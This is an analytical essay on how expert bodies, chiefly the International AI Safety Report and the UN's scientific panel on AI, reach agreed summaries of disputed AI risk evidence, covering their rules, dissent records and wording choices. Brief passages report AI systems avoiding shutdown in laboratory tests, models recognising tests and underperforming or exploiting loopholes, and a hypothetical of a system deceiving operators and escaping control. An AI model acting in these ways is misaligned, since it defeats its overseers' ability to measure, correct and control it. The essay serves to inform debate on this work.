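# How Expert Bodies Reach Agreed Factual Summaries of Disputed AI Risk Evidence

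## What an agreed summary of AI risk evidence is and why it is hard to reach

An agreed summary of AI risk evidence describes what research shows about the dangers of artificial intelligence and where experts differ. It counts as agreed when people who disagree about those dangers accept it as fair. Governments want such summaries because they must decide how to regulate and use AI while specialists give them contradictory advice. Their writers usually belong to an assessment body, a standing or temporary group that condenses existing research for decision-makers.

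Two international assessment bodies now cover AI. In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became its chair. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with guidance from over 100 experts. In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a separate forty-member panel, which gave its first findings in *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

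These bodies have to cover widely differing opinions. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Asked about such statements, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A text that both Coxon and Barral would accept as a fair account of the evidence would count as an agreed summary, even if it changed neither one's mind.

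### How it differs from advice, votes, averages and bargains

People can accept a text as fair without endorsing it. Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

The rules for Bengio's first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), barred policy recommendations and required neutrality on policy. Two people can accept the same account of how easily users get round a model's safeguards and still want different laws. But factual summaries and policy advice are never completely separate, because the choice of which risks to describe influences the reader. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025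 edition covered.

Some designs for expert bodies settle wording by majority vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested that an advisory council could amend the panel's annual report by a two-thirds majority and attach dissenting footnotes. But the vote count is not evidence about AI. A claim that passes by 27 votes to 13 is supported by the same studies as before, and without the footnotes readers would not learn what the 13 objected to.

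Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose half of a group puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the other half at 39%. The average is 20%, which nobody in the group believes. An agreed summary would give both estimates and the reasons for each.

Parties negotiating a compromise trade changes in wording until each can accept the text, and they often reach agreement by keeping it vague. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how governments could not agree on a full set of operating principles for the UN panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. That may be a sensible way to start an institution, but writers who summarize evidence this way produce sentences that no finding could contradict.

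### Definitions, facts, causes and values

People who argue about AI risk often argue about several things at once. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed such arguments using almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's reasoning into premises, including unstated ones, and a third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for claims that could not both be true. They labelled a disagreement a root if it did not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

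The earlier version of *Why They Disagree* distinguished four kinds of premise: definitional, factual, causal and moral. A September 2026 revision usefully divides the factual kind into current facts and forecasts.

For example, one guest, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, said the arguments that AI could cause human extinction were unfounded speculation. Another, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued that a sufficiently intelligent system with the wrong goals would deceive its operators and escape their control.

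- On definitions, they differ over what counts as science. Andreessen puts claims without testable hypotheses outside it, while Yudkowsky treats his account of how a system would improve itself as a concrete prediction.
- On facts, they differ over whether the extinction arguments contain anything testable. Yudkowsky names a specific moment to watch for, when a system can talk its way past its operators or bypass security measures.
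- On causes, Andreessen sees a contradiction in a machine that could destroy the world and yet be derailed by a coding bug. Yudkowsky lays out a path: the system finds security flaws, reaches the internet, and improves itself on computers that nobody is watching.

The models' analysis showed no clash of values between these two, but it did show one between Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both agree that automation will eliminate jobs. Altman considers the transition desirable, while Dalio thinks harm to many people calls for emergency planning even if the average person gains. Employment statistics could not resolve this disagreement.

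Koçak and colleagues compared the root disagreements with the premises speakers used, across all pairs that disagreed about extinction. The figures for definitions below are what remains after subtracting the other kinds.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises | What a factual summary can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | Report the tests so far and narrow the dispute |
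| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | Set out rival forecasts and their reasons; time decides |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | Settle it, where the data are open |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% | Identify it and leave it to politics |
| Definition | about 4% | about 5% | Fix one meaning and note the others |

Guests spend much of their time on current facts but seldom disagree about them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a good factual summary would end the argument about extinction, because questions of current fact, which such a summary settles best, account for less than a fifth of the roots of that disagreement. In the dispute over jobs, by contrast, forecasts make up nearly half of the roots. In the dispute over AI companions, a third of all disagreements concern values, although that sample is small.

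I would not lean on the exact percentages. 

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and most of the paired speakers never responded to each other. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but their check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements by kind. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some conflicts of value. Koçak and colleagues reply that a separate project, in which experts with opposing views worked together for months, also found that the dispute was mainly about causes and forecasts.

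When a dispute concerns current facts, as with AI's effect on jobs, summary writers can report the differing findings side by side. The United Nations panel reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and near-zero effects in Danish data. An optimist and a pessimist can accept both statements. Definitions are even easier to agree on. Bengio and colleagues, for example, state what they mean by "systemic risk" and add that the European Union's AI Act uses the term differently.

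### Why AI evidence is hard to summarise

Evidence about AI goes out of date within months. In their February report, which used material published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The UN panel's July report cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. On that trend, the half-hour figure was too low by a factor of two within five months of publication. The reported number of weekly AI users also rose, from at least 700 million in the February report to over a billion in the July one.

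Developers, the companies that build and train the most advanced models, also hold much of the evidence. They largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share, according to the UN panel. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. Readers can use the asterisks to see where to be careful, but there may be no independent measurement to check those sources against.

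Peer review is the usual filter in a scientific assessment, but it is too slow for much of the evidence on AI risk. The UK government's rules allowed from the start for some sources that had not been peer reviewed, and required "high-quality" sources instead. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gave criteria for quality, including that a source be an original contribution that advances the field. Applying that criterion takes judgement, and people who disagree about the risk may well disagree about which sources meet it.

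Other claims concern events that have not happened. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities they have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. In laboratory settings, for example, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Judging how much that reveals about a more capable system outside the laboratory requires a causal claim and a forecast, the two kinds of premise on which the podcast guests disagreed most. In September 2026, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can "plausibly extrapolate", and The Straits Times reported his view that experts still disagree about the latter.

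Even present abilities can be hard to measure. The UN panel warns that some models can tell when they are being tested and may then perform below their real ability on tests for dangerous skills. A low score could therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it underperformed, and a summary writer may be unable to tell which.

These delays and gaps create what both bodies call the evidence dilemma. The United Nations panel says that policymakers need evidence before they make far-reaching decisions about AI, but that the evidence may arrive too late to inform them. The panel considers the problem serious but not insurmountable. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work. The panel's shorter wording does not spell out this second danger, so a reader who fears hasty regulation more than late regulation may see it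 as an argument for haste.

Summary writers face a similar dilemma. If they wait for settled findings, they publish little and late, but if they include early results, they give each side sources to attack. The 2024 interim report was cautious and in many cases offered no confident view, on the grounds that a scientific consensus was still forming.

### Five choices in every procedure

Anyone who sets up a procedure for writing an agreed summary has to make five choices, whether or not they write them down.

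1. Who is admitted? The UK government rules gave each nation at the Bletchley summit a nominee on an advisory panel, with one more for the United Nations. Admission determines whose acceptance the finished text can show. If no developer takes part, a signature page is no evidence that developers find the text fair.
2. Who drafts? Under the same rules the chair appointed the writing group. Drafters decide which questions to ask and which studies to put first, and reviewers mostly react to what is already on the page.
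3. Who moderates? A moderator is a person or program that runs the exchange, sets the order of questions and proposes wording, without a vote on the substance. A secretariat did part of this job for Bengio's first report by collating comments and coordinating edits. The chair ran the meetings but also had the last word, so he was more than a moderator.
4. What is the decision rule, meaning the rule that settles the wording when members disagree? It may be a chair's ruling, as in Bengio's report, or the "broad consensus" of the UN panel. In the climate panel's summaries for policymakers, government delegates must accept every line.
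5. How does the text record dissent? The UK government rules offered panel members a footnote or an appendix. Writers can also describe the disagreement in the main text, where more people will read it.

The choices interact. With many members and a rule of unanimity, each member holds a veto, and I

ntergovernmental Panel on Climate Change delegates can use theirs on a single sentence. Vaguer wording is the likely price. A chair who rules alone can keep the text sharp, but then the dissent record has to do more of the work of keeping objectors on board.

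Some procedures start from people's beliefs rather than a draft. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several anonymous rounds, see the group's answers and reasons after each round, and may revise their own. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views work out together what they disagree about and what would settle it. They often search for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger dispute. If Andreessen said that a particular experimental result would make him take Yudkowsky's escape scenario seriously, then whether the experiment produces that result would be a crux for him.

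### Acceptance and accuracy

The text that such a procedure produces can be tested for acceptance and accuracy. Acceptance means that the parties to the dispute treat the text as fair, for instance by signing it or by citing it even where it hurts their own case. Accuracy means that its statements match the evidence available at the cut-off date and, for forecasts, what happened later.

A text can pass the first test and fail the second. If the members of a panel all rely on the same developer's test results and those results are wrong, they can agree unanimously on a false statement. They may also share an assumption that none of them questioned. Vague drafting causes a subtler failure, because members easily accept a sentence such as "AI may pose significant risks", but a later reader can check almost nothing in it.

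Readers can also reject an accurate summary because they distrust the people or the process behind it. A week after the UN panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had left unresolved how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. That objection would stand even if every finding in the report were correct.

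Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to test for accuracy because nobody can score them when they are published. Readers can check only the present-day findings they are based on and the reasoning that leads from those findings to the forecast.

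## The International AI Safety Report: a chair who decides

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the International AI Safety Report and has the final say on every sentence. As host of the Bletchley summit, the United Kingdom appointed him. It also provides the secretariat and will do so until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for the project, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

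The group has produced three main reports, each timed for a summit of governments.

| Report | Published | Summit | Experts involved | Nominating countries | Companies reviewing drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | Seoul | 75 | 30 | 0 |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Paris | 96 | 30 | 14 |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | Delhi | over 100 | 29 | 18 |

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited evidence from them, because they drive much of the progress in AI and publish research on its risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026.

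By late 2025, a yearly report had become too slow. In October, Bengio (2025) wrote in a short "key update", *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. That update covered new capabilities. A November update with the same main title (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

### How the rules work

When the UK government announced the rules in February 2024, it cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration. In Bengio's process, unlike the IPCC's, no government has to approve anything. The published rules set out six steps for producing a report.

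1. The chair decides what the report will cover.
2. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat advises on the choice of writers.
3. The writers draft, and an Expert Advisory Panel of nominees from governments and international organisations comments. The panel should meet at least twice for each report, with the chair presiding.
4. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.
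5. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides the substance.
6. The panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Members are therefore offered a note only after the chair has ruled, and using it does not reopen the text. Only panel members get this offer. Writers and senior advisers whom the chair overrules do not, although the report lists their names too. The rules also contain no procedure for choosing, replacing or overruling a chair.

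Panel members use the dissenting notes to record where they disagree with the text. The main text should cover disagreements in the wider expert community, because another rule is that the writers should acknowledge where and why those experts are divided. A report with no dissenting notes could therefore still describe a deeply divided field.

The panel includes both scientists and officials. In July 2025 its members included professors from Brazil and India, ministry staff from Kenya and Türkiye, and Sony's chief technology officer, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries after publication.

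No company or government could impose or delete a sentence in the first full edition, but both had input into its review. The UK government's page for the edition describes valuable input from industry leaders, and government officials sat on the panel that commented on the drafts. The UK government therefore goes too far when it states on the same page that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content.

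### Whether the rules changed

The 2024 rules covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and they called for a review before any later edition. The change log on the UK government page that hosts the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), records only one revision up to July 2025, an updated list of panel members. It does not show whether the review took place.

Bengio and colleagues describe a somewhat more elaborate process for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then received a consolidated draft, and the writers took up comments "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues do not mention the offer to have differing views noted, so it is unclear whether panel members still had that option.

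The disclaimer also changed. In 2024 and 2025 it stated that the report does not represent the chair's views, which was odd because the chair controlled the report's wording. The 2026 version states that the report "does not necessarily represent" those views.

All three reports also state that the writers, under the chair's leadership, collectively had discretion over the content. This is consistent with the chair's final authority as long as he and the writers agree. Nothing published shows him overruling them, so outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, he does so.

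### The one dissent on record

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* ends with a page headed "Differing views", which has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the general tone too negative and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked that later editions cover the effects of generative AI on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

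Seoighe complained about the report's emphasis and scope but disputed none of its findings. The rules leave decisions about emphasis and scope to the chair, and evidence about AI does little to settle them. The other 31 panel members put nothing on record.

In a new paragraph among the first full edition's key findings, Bengio and the other contributors warn that uncertainty about AI can "evoke fatalism" and stress that human decisions will determine the outcome. The interim report had already stated that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but the new paragraph is much closer to Seoighe's worry. It is not known whether he prompted it. The project eventually moved away from his position on scope, and the 2026 edition leaves human rights, fairness and privacy largely to other assessments such as the UN panel's.

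Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" page in its contents, though a member could also have recorded a disagreement in a footnote. Perhaps the later drafts satisfied everyone, or members saw little point in a note at the back of a report of more than 200 pages, or officials did not want to be on record against a text their own government supported.

### How the wording of disagreement changed

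Most of the disagreement is in the main text, and the writers have changed how they describe it. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is a good test of these descriptions because experts disagree so widely about it.

The interim report stated that experts had no consensus on how likely such risks were or when they might occur. It attributed the disagreement to differing expectations about society's efforts to limit the risks, how well those efforts will work, and how fast AI will improve. These are mostly causal claims and forecasts, as in the podcast disputes.

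Eight months later, Bengio and his co-authors reported a broad consensus that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. They found disagreement about the next several years: some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe.

This is better drafting, because people who think the whole idea is far-fetched and people who expect a catastrophe can both find their view in the passage. But from the word "some", a reader cannot tell whether the three groups are similar in size or whether one of them consists of a few people. The reasons for the disagreement also no longer appear beside it.

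*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a document from a conference of AI safety researchers, quotes the passage as the statement of where experts stand on loss of control. Other researchers are thus using its description of expert disagreement as a shared reference, which is the purpose of an agreed summary.

The agreed half of the passage relies partly on safety tests and has since become harder to check. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise such tests and exploit loopholes in them more often.

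The wording on the pace of progress changed even more.

- In May 2024 the writers described two camps. Some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely.
- In January 2025 they wrote that experts variously supported slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. They traced the split to different views of scaling, the practice of training models with ever more data and computing power.
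- In February 2026 the experts disappeared from the summary's sentence on this point. Progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

The 2026 wording gives a possible cause for two of the outcomes. Shortages of data or energy could bring a slowdown, and AI systems that speed up AI research could bring an acceleration. This is more useful to policymakers than a statement that some experts are optimistic, because they can watch for signs such as energy shortages. Bengio and colleagues also drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the Forecasting Research Institute.

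However, a list of plausible outcomes does not show who believes what, or whether the group that expected a slowdown in 2024 has shrunk. It is also very hard to prove wrong, because slower, unchanged and faster progress cover nearly everything that could happen. The summary does lean slightly toward continued improvement, since it describes current trends as consistent with it.

In the opening pages of editions before 2026, the contributors admitted, unusually, that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", about capabilities, risks and remedies. The page about the report in the 2026 edition has no such sentence, and its writers instead note a high degree of convergence on the core findings. They may well have converged, given how much more evidence they had, though part of the agreement could also come from the narrower scope or a change in who was writing.

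### The United States declines to back the 2026 edition

When the second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support it, though he said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Whether they objected to the content is unclear. The US government was then leaving international arrangements in general, and had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The Commerce Department, which had supplied the American panel member, did not respond to a request for comment.

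The American refusal came late. The first full edition lists Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department as the American nominee, and the July 2025 list has Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. The October 2025 update still gave the number of countries as 30. In February, Bengio and colleagues gave it as 29. The United States is the only country on the first full edition's list that is missing from the second's.

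The launch announcement from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), described the report as backed by a panel with nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". The total is 32, made up of 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

"Backing" the report required little of a government. The published rules do not ask any government to sign or approve the text. A government backed the report by nominating someone to the panel and leaving its name on the list. The panel gave what Bengio and colleagues call "technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy, and the disclaimer separates the report from the views of the supporting governments. By withdrawing, the United States gave up a seat that let its nominee comment and ask for a dissenting note, but not stop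 publication.

No published evidence shows that the text was changed to keep the United States on board. Bengio and colleagues attribute the narrower scope, which could be read as a concession, to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN panel. The sentence limiting the report's advisory panel to technical feedback could also be read as a concession, but Bengio had already used it in the October update, when the United States was still on board.

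The report lost some standing, but it is hard to say how much. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, no longer has a panel member whose job includes promoting the findings there. But American companies continued to review drafts, and researchers at American universities continued to write them. Ministers from Britain and India contributed forewords. Bengio expressed regret in general terms, saying that wider global consensus is better.

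Researchers have kept using the report since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, draws its proposals partly from the report, and the contributors to the Consensus include government representatives and staff of AI developers. But this is weaker evidence of independent acceptance than it seems, because Bengio and three of his senior advisers sit on the Consensus's fourteen-member steering committee.

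### Whether one person should decide

Speed is the best argument for a deciding chair. The evidence cutoff for the first full edition was 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released early test results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier systems on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a two-page note at the front and marked several key findings with a dagger referring to it. The note also covers a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January, the month of publication. A body that needed the consent of thirty governments would have struggled to add such a note before publication.

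The same note also shows the danger. In it, Bengio wrote in the first person that the results were evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, a question on which the report describes experts as divided. But he cautioned that nobody had yet published evidence of how o3 performed in the real world, and that the available information neither confirmed nor ruled out major new risks. Readers could also see that the note was his. Progress over the following year largely supported his view. According to the 2026 edition, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour.

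The launch announcement of February 2026 is a more awkward case. Instead of those half-hour tasks, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report described some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", and left out the word "reliably". Both statements can be true, since a system may complete a long task occasionally and a short one nearly every time. But journalists received the more striking version, and anyone who reads only the press release will miss the careful sentence agreed through months of review.

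Critics can also point to Bengio's own opinions. He has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed such fears as nonsense. LeCun did not contribute to any of the three reports. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so the two international assessments of AI are not fully independent of each other, despite their separate mandates.

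Bengio tries to keep his roles apart. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued that an international agreement on AI is in countries' rational interest, and the article notes that he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair. He also said in the interview that AI is advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which he thought "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Although the distinction between his roles is sincere, a reader who favours light regulation will probably hear that remark as advocacy, whichever role Bengio has in mind.

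The choice of writers matters more than what the chair tells journalists, because writers decide which studies to cite. Several of the 2026 writers work for organisations focused on AI risk or governance, such as SaferAI, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. People who choose such jobs tend to take the risks seriously, and a panel that comments on a finished draft can only partly correct for this. None of the writers listed an AI developer as an employer, however, and the contributors include two people who have argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did: Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser on all three reports, and Sayash Kapoor, a writer on the two full editions. The rules require a breadth of views among the experts, but nobody outside the project checks whether the chair has achieved it.

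Governments feel little ownership of the report because they have no veto over it. A minister who never approved a text can ignore it without embarrassment, and the United States suffered no consequences for its refusal. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a two-thirds rule for the UN panel, explicitly to encourage political buy-in. The rule would apply to changes of wording and, if consensus failed, to approval of the final report. It would tie members more closely to the text.

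On Bengio's 2026 panel of 32 nominees, that rule would require 22 votes to change a sentence or approve the report. Blocking publication would take at least eleven governments. Seoighe would have needed 21 allies to soften the tone of the interim report, but with them he could have rewritten it over the objections of the scientists who drafted it. That majority might have been protecting its governments' reputations as much as the evidence. A vote also might not have kept the United States involved, since a government that is leaving international bodies may not want to be outvoted in one.

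So far the chair's authority seems to have done more good than harm, because it has helped the report come out quickly and state disagreements plainly. It has done less for trust, because outsiders can do little to check whether he is fair. Some changes could help without giving anyone a veto. The secretariat could publish the comments that the writers rejected, with reasons. Writers could have the same right as panel members to add a dissenting note, and the participating countries could agree on a fixed term for the chair and a way to choose the next one.

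## The United Nations scientific panel: broad consensus among forty members

The United Nations panel already has some of the safeguards that Bengio's other report lacks. Its forty members serve three-year terms and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, neither of whom has final say over the text. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

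### What the General Assembly asked for

The idea for the panel came from an earlier UN advisory body on AI. According to Minkara (2026), that body spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that they needed a factual basis grounded in science. The UN General Assembly created the panel through resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs when the panel considers them necessary. Members may therefore describe what a policy has achieved but may not tell governments to adopt it. They must also leave out military uses of AI, so they cannot summarise the evidence on autonomous weapons, even if governments dispute it.

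The Secretary-General had to issue an open call for candidates and recommend forty people, whom the General Assembly then appointed to the panel. He had to consider expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, which matters for the later dispute over conflicts of interest.

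The forty members come from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members, and eight members come from African countries. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, yet the two countries hold four seats between them, so neither can dominate the panel. But restricting seats by nationality does little to limit employers' influence. For example, the French member, Barral, works for Google DeepMind.

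The resolution contains no decision rule and does not mention disagreement among experts. Governments left both matters to the panel.

### The vote on the members

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

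The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, the news agency AP (2026) reported. She said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

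Most of these objections concern governance, and the panel has no power to govern. The complaint about selection is more relevant to whether people will accept the panel's summaries. Guterres, the Secretary-General, said the forty were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by two UN agencies and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the panel's secretariat. This arrangement is not improper, but a review by UN bodies will not be very reassuring to an outsider who suspects the UN of picking a sympathetic panel.

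The United States, whose companies lead the field, had also declined to support Bengio's other report, so neither international assessment has its backing. Two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, sit on the UN panel, but as individuals rather than as representatives of their government.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the Ukrainian delegate said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

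### Three months of drafting

The members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. In that time they met once in person, for three days in Madrid, and more than sixty times online. Bengio described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June, as recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated transcript.

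The panel split into seven working groups:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the seven groups by how much they thought they could contribute to each. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, close to a pure moderator, who kept it on schedule and raised problems at the weekly plenary but had no extra say on the substance. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each of the seven groups, made urgent decisions about the text, and its meetings were also open to every member.

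Three people from the United Nations University supported the editing and drafting. To protect the panel's scientific independence, they answered to the panel on substance and to the university on administration. Another nine rapporteurs came from UN agencies and departments. In June, the British delegate asked how panel members and others had shared the drafting. Ressa replied that the work was collective but didn't give a breakdown.

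The members mention no review by outside experts when they describe how they prepared the United Nations report. They present the report as a foundation for wider consultation later. This is understandable given the deadline, but the report shows signs of haste, such as inconsistent versions of the same statistic. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. According to the economics chapter, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940.

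The forecasts contain a more serious discrepancy. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The footnote gives 1.2% as the forecast for productivity growth as a whole, only part of which would come from AI. An outside economist would probably have caught this.

### What counts as broad consensus

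The members' disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that nobody is expected to endorse every point. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

The co-chairs gave the General Assembly somewhat different accounts of how much agreement a finding needed. Ressa said forty scientists "must agree", and the most contested findings required the most evidence and negotiation. Bengio said seeking consensus sometimes meant writing about things on which a "sufficient majority" agreed. Neither gave a minimum number, and readers cannot tell whether 21 members or 39 support a contested finding.

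In Madrid, the members discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a single conclusion held up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished report and either sign off or decline. Anyone who declined could have their disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not stop publication. Bengio said that no member declined.

The lack of objections suggests that nobody rejected the report as a whole, but it is weak evidence of agreement on any particular paragraph, because the procedure discouraged objections. Suppose an economist on the panel accepts nearly everything in the report but thinks one paragraph on jobs is wrong. She can decline to sign off on three months of her colleagues' work, or she can sign and rely on the disclaimer that members need not endorse every point. Most people would sign. Footnotes, which the original rules of Bengio's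 other report made available to advisory panel members, suit a narrow objection better.

Ressa also told delegates that any member who could not support a formulation could register that, and that "dissent stays visible". It may have been visible to other members, but the published report has no record of dissent. The panel also restricts access to its meetings and documents, which helps protect members from pressure by governments and companies but also hides which sentences they argued about.

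A rule of broad consensus tends to remove claims that a minority holds strongly. Ressa said that "consensus has a cost" because a group of forty builds "toward the center", so the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Her conclusion holds only if the members who gave way were the more worried ones. She says the debate ranged from risks to opportunities, so members who thought the dangers were overstated presumably gave way on some points too. The report may put the risks near the upper end of what those members would accept.

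Such a process also makes it hard to agree on probabilities. Forty people can agree that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" even if some put the chance at one in a thousand and others at one in three. The preliminary report contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Testing the report against its mandate

The members write that they have a mandate to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". In the resolution, governments asked them only to synthesise and analyse existing research, so the members' description of the job is more demanding. It is also better, but they have not yet done much of the work it describes.

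The findings and the chapter on gaps run to more than thirty pages, in which the members state outright only twice that experts disagree.

- In a footnote on economic forecasts, they report from a survey of economists and other forecasters that "the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances".
- In a box on elections, they write that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent cases while "others contest that characterization". They do not explain who the others are or why they object.

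A looser count would include passages that set out conflicting results. The best of these covers economic growth and includes both sceptical and enthusiastic forecasts. Cautious forecasters estimate that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity over ten years. Mid-range estimates are that it will raise gross domestic product by 5% to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The members attribute these differences to the forecasters' assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how much new work appears.

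The passage on elections looks worse beside an earlier chapter, where the members refer without qualification to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". Anyone who reads only that chapter will not learn that experts dispute how to interpret such cases.

The larger omissions concern the future. The members say the field is advancing towards agentic networks and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". They mention that shortages of energy and data hamper progress, but not that some experts expect progress to stall. Less than two weeks before publication, Bengio had told the General Assembly that nobody can predict the future and that progress could stop or continue at its current rate.

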